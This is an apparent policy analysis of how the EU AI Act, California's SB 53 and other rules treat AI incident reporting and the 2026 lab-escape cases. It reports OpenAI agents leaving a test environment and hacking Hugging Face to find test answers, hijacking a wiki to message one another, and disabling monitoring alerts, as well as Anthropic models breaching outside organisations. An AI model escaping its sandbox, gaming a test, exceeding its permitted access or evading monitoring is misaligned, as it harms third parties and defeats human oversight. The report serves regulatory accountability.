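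Even full compliance with the Act might not raise companies' scores on the Index much. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. The Act requires companies to give these facts to customers and, on request, to the AI Office, but not to publish them. The training summaries should raise scores more, because companies scored poorly on training data in all three editions of the Index.

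### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep their training methods and some safety findings secret. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's bioweapon safeguards could help an attacker do the same. Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to protect confidential information they receive.

But secrecy also protects weak arguments, such as those METR criticised in Anthropic's risk reports, from outside criticism. If only the AI Office sees a company's evidence, a mistake that the Office's staff miss may go unnoticed. Researchers also can't compare how two companies tested for the same danger unless both publish their methods.

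IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose far more than most AI developers do. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and the Index found such companies considerably more transparent than the rest. The leading labs have more to lose from publishing their training methods, so not all of their low scores reflect needless secrecy.

*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues for planning disclosures around the people who will use them. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that has published its own recommendations on disclosure and is one of Allison-Hope's clients. They cite Anthropic's reports on misuse of its models, which help governments and security teams recognise similar threats. One case in the September 2026 report was a surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Such reports show that companies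 can publish specific information about dangerous uses.

The same approach could give companies an excuse to withhold information if they alone decide what each audience needs. Measure 10.2 has this weakness, because a company that considers its model's risks acceptable may also conclude that nobody outside needs a summary to assess them. The AI Office could instead hold that outside experts usually help to assess systemic risks, which would make publication the norm.

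Companies could still remove dangerous details and valuable training methods, but they should mark each removal and tell the AI Office the reason. The public would then at least know that something was missing, and the Office could challenge a company that removed embarrassing test results by claiming they were trade secrets.

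## When must an incident be reported, and what can the regulator do?

Companies must tell regulators about some of the harm their AI causes, even if they don't tell the public. The AI Act sets one reporting duty for providers of systemic-risk models and another for providers of high-risk systems. Both depend on the Act's definition of a "serious incident".

### The four harms

Article 3(49), in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these harms:

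- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad. Suppose hospital software misses a tumour and a doctor who relies on it sends the patient home. The software's mistake indirectly led to the harm, even though the doctor made the final decision. Without "indirectly", providers could avoid reporting whenever a person had acted on the system's output.

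A disruption of critical infrastructure meets the definition only if it is irreversible, so a two-day power cut might not count if engineers fully restored the supply, although a death during the power cut would. A breach of fundamental rights, however, does not have to be serious. Read literally, the definition covers a single applicant whom an employer illegally rejected because of the Lyon firm's program. The Act also does not specify how much damage to property is "serious" or whether deleting a company's data counts as damage to property. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has widely criticised the vague and undefined terms because companies struggle to build reporting procedures around them.

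Hacking is not one of the four harms, so an AI agent that breaks into a company's network and leaves without copying or damaging anything may not have caused a serious incident. If it copies customers' personal data, the third harm could apply, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

### The duty on model providers

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and document serious incidents and to report the relevant information, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". Where appropriate, they must also inform national authorities. The Act does not set a deadline in days for these reports.

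The reporting duty applies to companies that make models, but the definition of a reportable incident covers only incidents involving AI systems. This mismatch makes little difference when a chatbot or agent built on the model causes the harm, but it matters more if thieves copy a model's parameters from the developer's servers, because no AI system has necessarily malfunctioned.

The *Code of Practice* partly closes this gap. Its deadlines depend on whether the signatory's model was involved. They cover serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying its own parameters to another computer. But the safety chapter's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over the Code, so a signatory could argue that a breach that causes none of the four harms is not a serious incident and needs no report.

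Lawyers and compliance specialists are debating how far the duty to report extends. Hennis (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026) questions whether the Act required a report that OpenAI submitted. Herbosch (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, 2026) considers OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

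### Deadlines under the Code

Signatories must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The table compares these deadlines with those for high-risk systems under Article 73.

| | Code: systemic-risk models | Article 73: high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
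| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other listed harms | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a "widespread infringement", which affects people in several member states |
| When the time starts | When the company learns that its model was involved | When the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident |
| Who receives the report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | National authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |

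The Code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances. A company must report if a connection between its model and the harm is reasonably likely, even without proof that the model caused it.

Suppose criminals use a model to break into a hospital's network on 1 March, and the provider learns of the model's involvement on 10 March. The first report is due five days later, by 15 March. If the incident is still unresolved, the provider must send an update by 12 April and at least every four weeks after that. If the hospital and the provider resolve the incident on 20 April, the final report is due 60 days later, by 19 June. If a patient also died because of the attack, the provider would have 10 days to report the death, but the five-day deadline for the attack would come first.

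Starting the reporting period when the company learns that its model was involved is fair to the company, which may have no way of knowing who attacked a hospital or with what tools. But it also gives a company that doesn't look for incidents more time than one that does. Measure 9.1 limits this problem by requiring signatories to check sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for customers and others to report incidents.

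### What a report contains

The first report must cover seven points, as far as the company knows them:

1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
5. the available evidence of its involvement
6. the company's response
7. any action the company recommends to the authorities

The final report must add a root-cause analysis. For the hospital attack, the provider would have to explain which of the model's outputs helped the attackers, which prompts produced them, and how the attackers got past the model's safeguards. It would also have to report any patterns found in its monitoring that are probably connected to the attack, such as earlier failed attempts.

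The company can leave gaps in the first report if it points them out. It can put several similar incidents in one report, but the deadlines for the first incident still apply. It must keep its records for at least five years.

The Commission published a reporting form on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). The law firm act legal points out in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the form has no clear field for marking a report as a first report, an update or a final one. The firm also notes the Commission's assurance that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether that will always hold in practice.

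#### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. For example, an AI agent might try to shut down a water-treatment plant and fail only because an employee notices in time. When signatories report a serious incident, they must include any pattern of near misses connected to it. They must also use what they learn to improve their risk assessments. A near miss on its own has no reporting deadline.

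The lack of a requirement to report near misses is a weakness, because they can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. EU aviation law, for example, generally requires reports of dangerous near-collisions within 72 hours. Reporting every blocked action by an AI agent would overwhelm the AI Office, but the Code could require reports of near misses that only luck or a last-minute human intervention kept from becoming serious incidents.

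### Reporting by high-risk systems

Article 73 requires the provider to report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than the deadlines in the table. The provider can send an incomplete report first.

Suppose an update makes the Lyon firm's program reject every applicant over 50, in breach of EU law on age discrimination. The supermarket notices on 1 June but tells the firm only on 12 June. On a strict reading, the 15 days started when the supermarket noticed, so the firm has until 16 June. The provider and the deployer therefore need to agree in advance on who contacts whom.

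After reporting, the firm must investigate, assess the risk and correct the program. During its investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the program in a way that could hide the cause. Retraining the program immediately, for example, might destroy evidence of what went wrong. The Code's measures on incident reporting contain no equivalent rule for models, though signatories must keep their documentation. The national authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

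Article 73 requires providers of medical devices, and some providers that must already report incidents under comparable EU laws, to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A manufacturer whose diagnostic software injures a patient would report the injury under the medical device rules instead.

#### When the duty starts

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, and the Omnibus did not change it. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those the Omnibus postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. The duty is therefore formally in force, but providers probably have nothing to report under it until then.

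The exemption for systems already on the market by then also covers incident reports. If the Lyon firm launches its program in time and keeps the same design, Article 73 will not require it to report discrimination by the program.

The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but it published a draft on 26 September and accepted comments until 7 November. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the draft presents incident reports as an early warning for authorities and a way to hold providers accountable. Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance*, 2025). The Commission still presented the text as a draft in May 2026, and no final version seems to have followed. The delay is less urgent because the high-risk rules have been postponed, but the definition of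 a serious incident also applies to models, whose providers already have to report.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can look into a model provider on its own initiative, after a complaint from a company that builds on a model, or after a warning from the Scientific Panel. National authorities can also ask it to step in. Each successive article gives the Office more intrusive powers, though it does not always have to use them in order.

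**Requests for information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn the company of possible fines. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, as of 6 December 2026, the Commission had gone no further than requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic.

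Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, if the information it has is not enough to judge compliance. For a systemic-risk model, it can also run tests to investigate a danger to the EU, without first showing that the company's documents were inadequate. It can request access through an API (the connection software uses to send requests to a model) or other technical means, including source code. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

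Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores one of these "requests", as the Act calls them. The provider can instead offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

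Article 93 lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties to evaluate models and report incidents. If a company fails to report an incident, the Commission can demand the facts under Article 91 and fine the company, but it is less clear whether it can request a corrective measure.

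The AI Office has stronger investigative powers over AI systems than over models. Under the Omnibus, it can inspect the premises of a company whose system it supervises and order the company to preserve documents. To force the company to cooperate, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. Articles 91 to 93, which set out its powers over models, include none of these. The AI Office could inspect OpenAI's offices over a suspected breach involving ChatGPT, but for one involving only the underlying model, it would have to rely on information requests and access to the model.

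### Fines, with or without the Code

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The lower limit for small companies applies only to fines for AI systems, not to fines for models under Article 101, so a small model provider with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €15 million. Any fine must still be proportionate, so the Commission could hardly justify the maximum for a minor breach by such a company.

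Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- breaks the Act's rules for models
- fails to answer a request for information, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers
- fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested
- refuses access to a model for an evaluation

Before the Commission fines a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

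These grounds apply whether or not the company signed the Code. Meta refused to sign, and the Commission cannot fine it for that or simply for missing the Code's five-day deadline. But if Meta had a systemic-risk model and waited two months to report that the model had caused a death, the Commission could fine it for breaking Article 55. Meta would have to show that it had another adequate way of complying, and the Code's 10-day deadline would be an obvious comparison.

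A company that signs the Code can still be fined, but the Commission must take its commitments under the Code into account when setting the fine.

The Act gives model providers less explicit credit for reporting their own mistakes than it gives companies fined over AI systems. When national authorities set fines for AI systems, they must consider whether the company reported the breach itself or they learned of it another way, and how well the company cooperated. Article 101, which covers fines for model providers, lists neither factor. The Commission can still consider both when it judges what fine is proportionate, and it would be wise to announce that it will. Often only the developer knows that its model was involved in an incident, and it has less reason to come forward if doing so might not reduce the fine.

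## Do the rules cover a model that escapes during testing?

Whether the AI Act covers an escaped model depends mostly on whether its developer has already released it in the EU. The Act excludes research and testing before release. In the best-known case of summer 2026, a model that OpenAI never planned to sell did most of the hacking, but a second model that took part was already on the European market.

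### The incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents running on these models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained "limited private data".

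Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The next day OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told Hugging Face and the public. OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent use the internet without permission, and on 5 July the company opened a security incident after agents caused an outage. The people leading that response did not realise the agents had been communicating with one another, and the hacking tests resumed.

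OpenAI (2026) first attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it clarified that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. According to the August account, the prototype played the main role. Agents running on Sol repeated one of the attacks and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

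On 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Anthropic later found a fourth case. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that another model in the same tests recognised that its target was real and stopped on its own.

Two older OpenAI cases came to light in September. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and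 that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

| Incident | When it became public | Formal report to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Yes |
| Anthropic and three organisations | 31 July | Anthropic informed the Commission; unclear whether by formal report |
| OpenAI and the German-language wiki, spring | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Accounts conflict |
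| OpenAI and RubyGems, May | 11 September | None as of 18 September |

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

#### Was either model on the EU market?

OpenAI never supplied the prototype to customers. But the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol has been released in Europe. Its provider must therefore secure the model and report serious incidents.

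The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Under that approach, the version of Sol that OpenAI tested with its safeguards off is the same model as the one it sold, even though the tested version refused fewer hacking requests. This would make it difficult for OpenAI to argue that it did not sell the version it tested.

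The guidelines might even cover the prototype, which OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to Sol. The AI Office could treat the two as versions of one model if they came from the same main training run, but it couldn't make that argument if OpenAI trained the prototype separately.

It matters less that Hugging Face is an American company, because once a systemic-risk model is on the EU market, the Article 55(1)(c) duty to report incidents does not depend on where they happened. But the separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks refers to risks "at Union level". This may be why the Commission has asked, as Stanciuc mentions, whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

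#### Did a listed harm occur?

This is the hardest step. Nobody died, and there is no sign of an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The remaining possibilities are serious harm to property and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

The agents took over servers and obtained credentials that Hugging Face then had to secure, but it is unclear whether this amounts to "serious harm to property". The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems refers to 5% of the purchase price, according to Freshfields. That measure is more useful for a damaged machine than for a copied dataset, which the owner still has.

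The fundamental-rights category could apply if the private data included personal data that EU law protects. OpenAI's summary doesn't specify whether it did. The clearest harm linked to Sol is that private test data was copied into a public dataset, but test questions are not normally personal data.

OpenAI called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident", so the company would find it awkward to argue that the harm was trivial. But an incident can be alarming without causing any of the four harms on the list.

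#### When did the five days end?

The Code's five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked the breach to its models, so the deadline was 25 July. If the AI Office decided that the 19 July alert was enough to start the five days, the deadline would have been 24 July.

The warnings in May and early July don't change this date, because the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face. They are more relevant to whether OpenAI managed its risks properly, since a company that saw an agent on the internet without permission in May should have been investigating by June what else its agents could reach.

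#### What did OpenAI file?

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that a Commission official said both companies had informed the Commission before going public, so OpenAI must have made contact by 21 July, four days before the deadline.

It is not clear whether this first contact was the formal report or a less detailed warning. If it contained what OpenAI knew about each point the Code requires, OpenAI met the deadline. A phone call or a short email might not have been enough.

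Filing a report also doesn't prove that OpenAI had to file one. A careful company might report an incident it believes is exempt, especially two weeks before its regulator gains the power to fine it.

#### Could the Commission fine OpenAI for events in July?

The duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The break-in and OpenAI's announcement both came before that date.

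The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bars penalties heavier than those that applied at the time of an offence. The Commission would therefore have trouble fining OpenAI for a failing that ended in July. It would have a better case if the failing continued into August, for example if OpenAI still had an inadequate risk assessment for Sol or still owed a report. The Commission can also fine a company for misleading answers to requests sent after 2 August, whatever the date of the incident.

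### Are tests before release exempt?

#### The case for an exemption

The lawyer Barry Scannell relies on two parts of the Act. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they are placed on the market. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's August paper for the German think tank cep, similarly argues that the most consequential AI security incident so far probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal.

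For the prototype, this argument is strong. Neither provision makes an exception for a test that goes wrong. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside the test environment, so their escape was an accident and not a real-world test.

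The argument is much weaker for Sol. Both exclusions end when a model is placed on the market, so neither covers later tests of a model the company already sells. The separate exemption for scientific research does not help OpenAI either, because Sol is a commercial product.

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish their work on platforms such as Hugging Face may have duties under the Act, so a doctoral student could face legal risk for uploading a model. Under the exemption, however, a company might have no duties under the Act for an unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face.

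#### The Commission's answer

The Commission argues that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. This makes sense as policy, because legislators excluded laboratory work to avoid hindering research, and that reason is much weaker once the work harms people outside the laboratory. The EU's Court of Justice also tends to read exceptions narrowly and in light of their purpose.

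The Act's wording supports this argument less, because a model reaches the market only when a company supplies it commercially. OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face. An agent that damages a server in Frankfurt affects the EU market, but nobody has offered the model to a customer there.

Under the Act's definition, effects on the EU market help determine whether a risk is systemic, but they do not bring an excluded model back under the Act. The rule on output used in the EU does not do so either, because that rule covers only AI systems.

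#### The words "development" and "lifecycle"

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, under which providers must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the "development" of their models, as well as from their release or use. Under Recital 115, providers should also report a serious incident caused by a model's "development or use". This wording strongly suggests that the Act covers at least some of what happens in a laboratory.

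Scannell's side could reply that the duties begin when a model is released, but then also cover how the company developed it. On that reading, OpenAI is responsible for how it developed and tested Sol, but not for a separate model that it never sells. This seems the most natural way to reconcile Article 55 with the exclusions.

The Code of Practice's wording goes further. Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under the Code includes development before release. Taken by itself, the phrase covers an escape during testing.

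But the Code applies to general-purpose models as the Act defines them. If Article 3(63) excludes the prototype from that definition, the Code's commitment does not apply to it either. The phrase is more useful against a signatory that claims its duties for a released model do not cover what happens in the laboratory.

One duty clearly can begin before release. A provider must notify the Commission if it learns, while still training a model, that the model will meet the test for systemic risk. This suggests that legislators saw the period before release as at least partly the regulator's business, though the duty concerns models intended for the market.

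#### A failure of risk assessment

According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then not need to prove that a listed harm occurred or that a report was late.

The AI Office could ask whether OpenAI's assessment of Sol considered what its agents might do in a hacking test with their safeguards off. The Code requires signatories to consider loss of control and cyber offence. OpenAI has acknowledged that it needs stronger protections during evaluations and better monitoring of internal tests.

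That acknowledgement does not prove a breach, because Article 55 requires a provider to assess and reduce risks, not to guarantee that nothing will go wrong. The AI Office would have to show that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate given what it knew at the time, and the warnings in May and early July would be important evidence. The research exemption would also come up again if the failure concerned only the prototype.

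#### The next incident may be harder to reach

Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, who is a member of the Scientific Panel, warn that developers may not have to report future incidents. The Act supports this warning more firmly than it supports their view that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. That case involved a released model, an outside victim and stolen data. Suppose that next time only an unreleased model escapes, and its developer shuts it down after two days, before it damages anything. The research exclusion would probably apply, and none of the four harms would have occurred. The developer could therefore leave the escape unreported, even though it revealed a serious weakness in the developer's controls.

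Küsters points out that companies run their most demanding capability tests before release, so the gap is where the danger may be greatest. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. He suggests that the Commission clarify how companies should report incidents from such tests, through the Code, guidance or a dedicated mechanism.

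Guidance would help with released models such as Sol, but it cannot remove an exclusion in the Act. To cover unreleased models reliably, legislators would have to amend Article 2(8) and the definition in Article 3(63). A narrow amendment could require a report whenever a model under development gains unauthorised access to systems outside the company. Ordinary research would stay exempt, and developers would not have to decide, before contacting the AI Office, whether a stolen dataset counts as property.

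### Do the same rules cover the other incidents?

For Anthropic, the answer again depends on which models were involved and whether they were on sale in the EU at the time. Breaking into three organisations seems at least as serious as breaking into one, but unauthorised access is not itself a listed harm, so the AI Office would need to know what each model copied, changed or damaged.

The RubyGems case looks weaker. If OpenAI's account is right and its agents only performed harmless tasks and collected public information, there was no serious incident to report. If the researchers are right that the agents tried to exploit a flaw, the attempt could be a near miss, which has no reporting deadline on its own. The AI Office would need evidence that the agents succeeded and caused one of the listed harms.

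The Commission's confirmation that OpenAI filed no formal report is therefore not a finding that the company broke the law, although Euractiv's article presents the report as required. The article also acknowledges that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. It suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty fairly narrowly, since the company reported what seems to be its most serious known incident but not this one.

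The German-language wiki case is harder to assess because news articles disagree about whether OpenAI reported it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* said on 7 September that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report about it. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the case.

The Commission may have been referring to the earlier report on Hugging Face. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes the spokesperson Thomas Regnier at the same briefing and says that OpenAI had sent "an incident report", but does not specify which incident it covered.

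The wiki may have the closest connection to Europe, since *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) links it to Graz, Austria. The agents wrote about 18,000 posts over two months, according to The Next Web, but nobody has shown that they stole anything or caused measurable harm. A case with a European victim could be easier to connect to the EU and still not count as a serious incident.

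None of OpenAI's monitoring caught the wiki takeover, and outside researchers found it.

### What has the Commission done so far?

#### Requests for information

Two days before its new powers took effect, the Commission announced that it was adding 38 people to the AI Office to monitor AI companies, according to McNeil.

The first formal requests for information went out at the end of August to more than 30 providers, Cornelißen writes. Regnier said one set of questions covered safety and security and another covered copyright and transparency. The requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request.

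On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time" for these providers "to get their house in order". He warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, but he did not order either company to do anything.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave more details in two October speeches. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes both. On 9 October, she said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. In Dublin on 14 October, she listed the topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, but named no companies.

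Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic the same day. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

The August and October dates can both be right if the AI Office first wrote to a large group of providers and later sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents. Stanciuc places the requests to these two companies in October. The speeches do not give an exact date, so the two companies may have received general questions earlier.

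#### The Scientific Panel's special meeting

Virkkunen's remarks on 9 October opened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel. According to the European Commission, the panel's members discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves.

The Commission sought expert advice on the subject at the meeting. Its description of the meeting does not mention a formal alert to the AI Office or any conclusions about OpenAI or Anthropic, so the meeting is not evidence that the panel thought either company had broken the Act.

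#### Possible formal investigations

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc's account. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies.

Neither company responded immediately to Bloomberg's request for comment. OpenAI had earlier publicly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, which it called a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation. Cooperation and a public apology do not settle whether OpenAI complied with the Act.

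If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI, its strongest case on the available evidence would be about how the company assessed and controlled Sol. OpenAI would have its best chance of winning in court if the case were based only on the unreleased prototype.

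## How would the same incident be handled outside the EU?

Outside the EU, no AI law clearly required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. California, New York and Illinois require reports mostly after deaths, injuries or enormous damage. China's AI rules deal with illegal content, and the United Kingdom relies on laws written for data breaches and human hackers. American authorities have still acted against OpenAI under consumer protection and public nuisance law.

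The table shows how each country's or state's rules would apply to the same incident, in which a developer's agents, some running on an unreleased model, hack another company during a test.

| | EU | California | New York | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of systemic-risk models | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | Same as California | Providers of generative AI services to the public | The hacked company |
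| Trigger | One of four harms | One of four "critical safety incidents" | Same as California | Illegal content or illegal use | A personal data breach that puts people at risk |
| Deadline | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Promptly" | 72 hours |
| Do unreleased models count? | Probably not | Yes | Yes | No | Makes no difference |
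| Who receives the report | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Internet regulator and other authorities | Data protection regulator |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Suspension of the service, or penalties under other laws | £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
| Was a report due in July 2026? | Uncertain | Doubtful | No, the law starts in 2027 | Not under the AI rules | Only if the agents took personal data |

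### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), covers anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, so a developer has duties before it releases anything. It must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
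- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both, but the known damage was far below $1 billion.

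Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, therefore rule out the three categories that require actual harm. The two lawyers, who work at the Institute for Law and AI, then divide the deception category into three tests:

1. **Did the models deceive OpenAI?** They got around restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
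2. **Was this outside an evaluation designed to elicit it?** Arguably yes. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, but it had not designed the test to make them deceive their developer or attack a real company.
3. **Did the incident demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk?** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest test to meet. Most improvements in capability increase the potential for harm to some extent, and this incident was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

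All three answers must be yes, so Arnold and Llerena doubt that OpenAI had to report. One could reasonably argue that the last test was met, because an autonomous cyberattack is one of the dangers the law names and the agents showed that they could carry one out. But that would not settle whether the agents had deceived OpenAI.

SB 53 also has a practical flaw. A reporting duty is supposed to start an investigation, but the duty in SB 53 depends on whether the model was deceptive and how dangerous its behaviour was, which the developer may not know until someone has investigated.

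If the breach did qualify, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August. It could have been very short, because California requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the developer was using the model internally. OpenAI would not have had to explain how the agents got out, how long it took to notice or whether there had been earlier warnings.

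A different OpenAI incident fits the deception category better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This comes much closer to subverting a developer's monitoring, though the catastrophic-risk test would still apply.

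SB 53 also requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, though they can set another reasonable schedule. They must also follow their own published safety frameworks, and the state can seek a penalty if they do not. Poor security that led to an escape could therefore violate the law even if the escape itself was not reportable.

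Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has said it was a mistake that the law did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but in August asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to the July breach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the amendments brought the law closer to California's but kept a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. If the law had applied and the 72 hours had started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report the breach, two days less than under the EU's Code.

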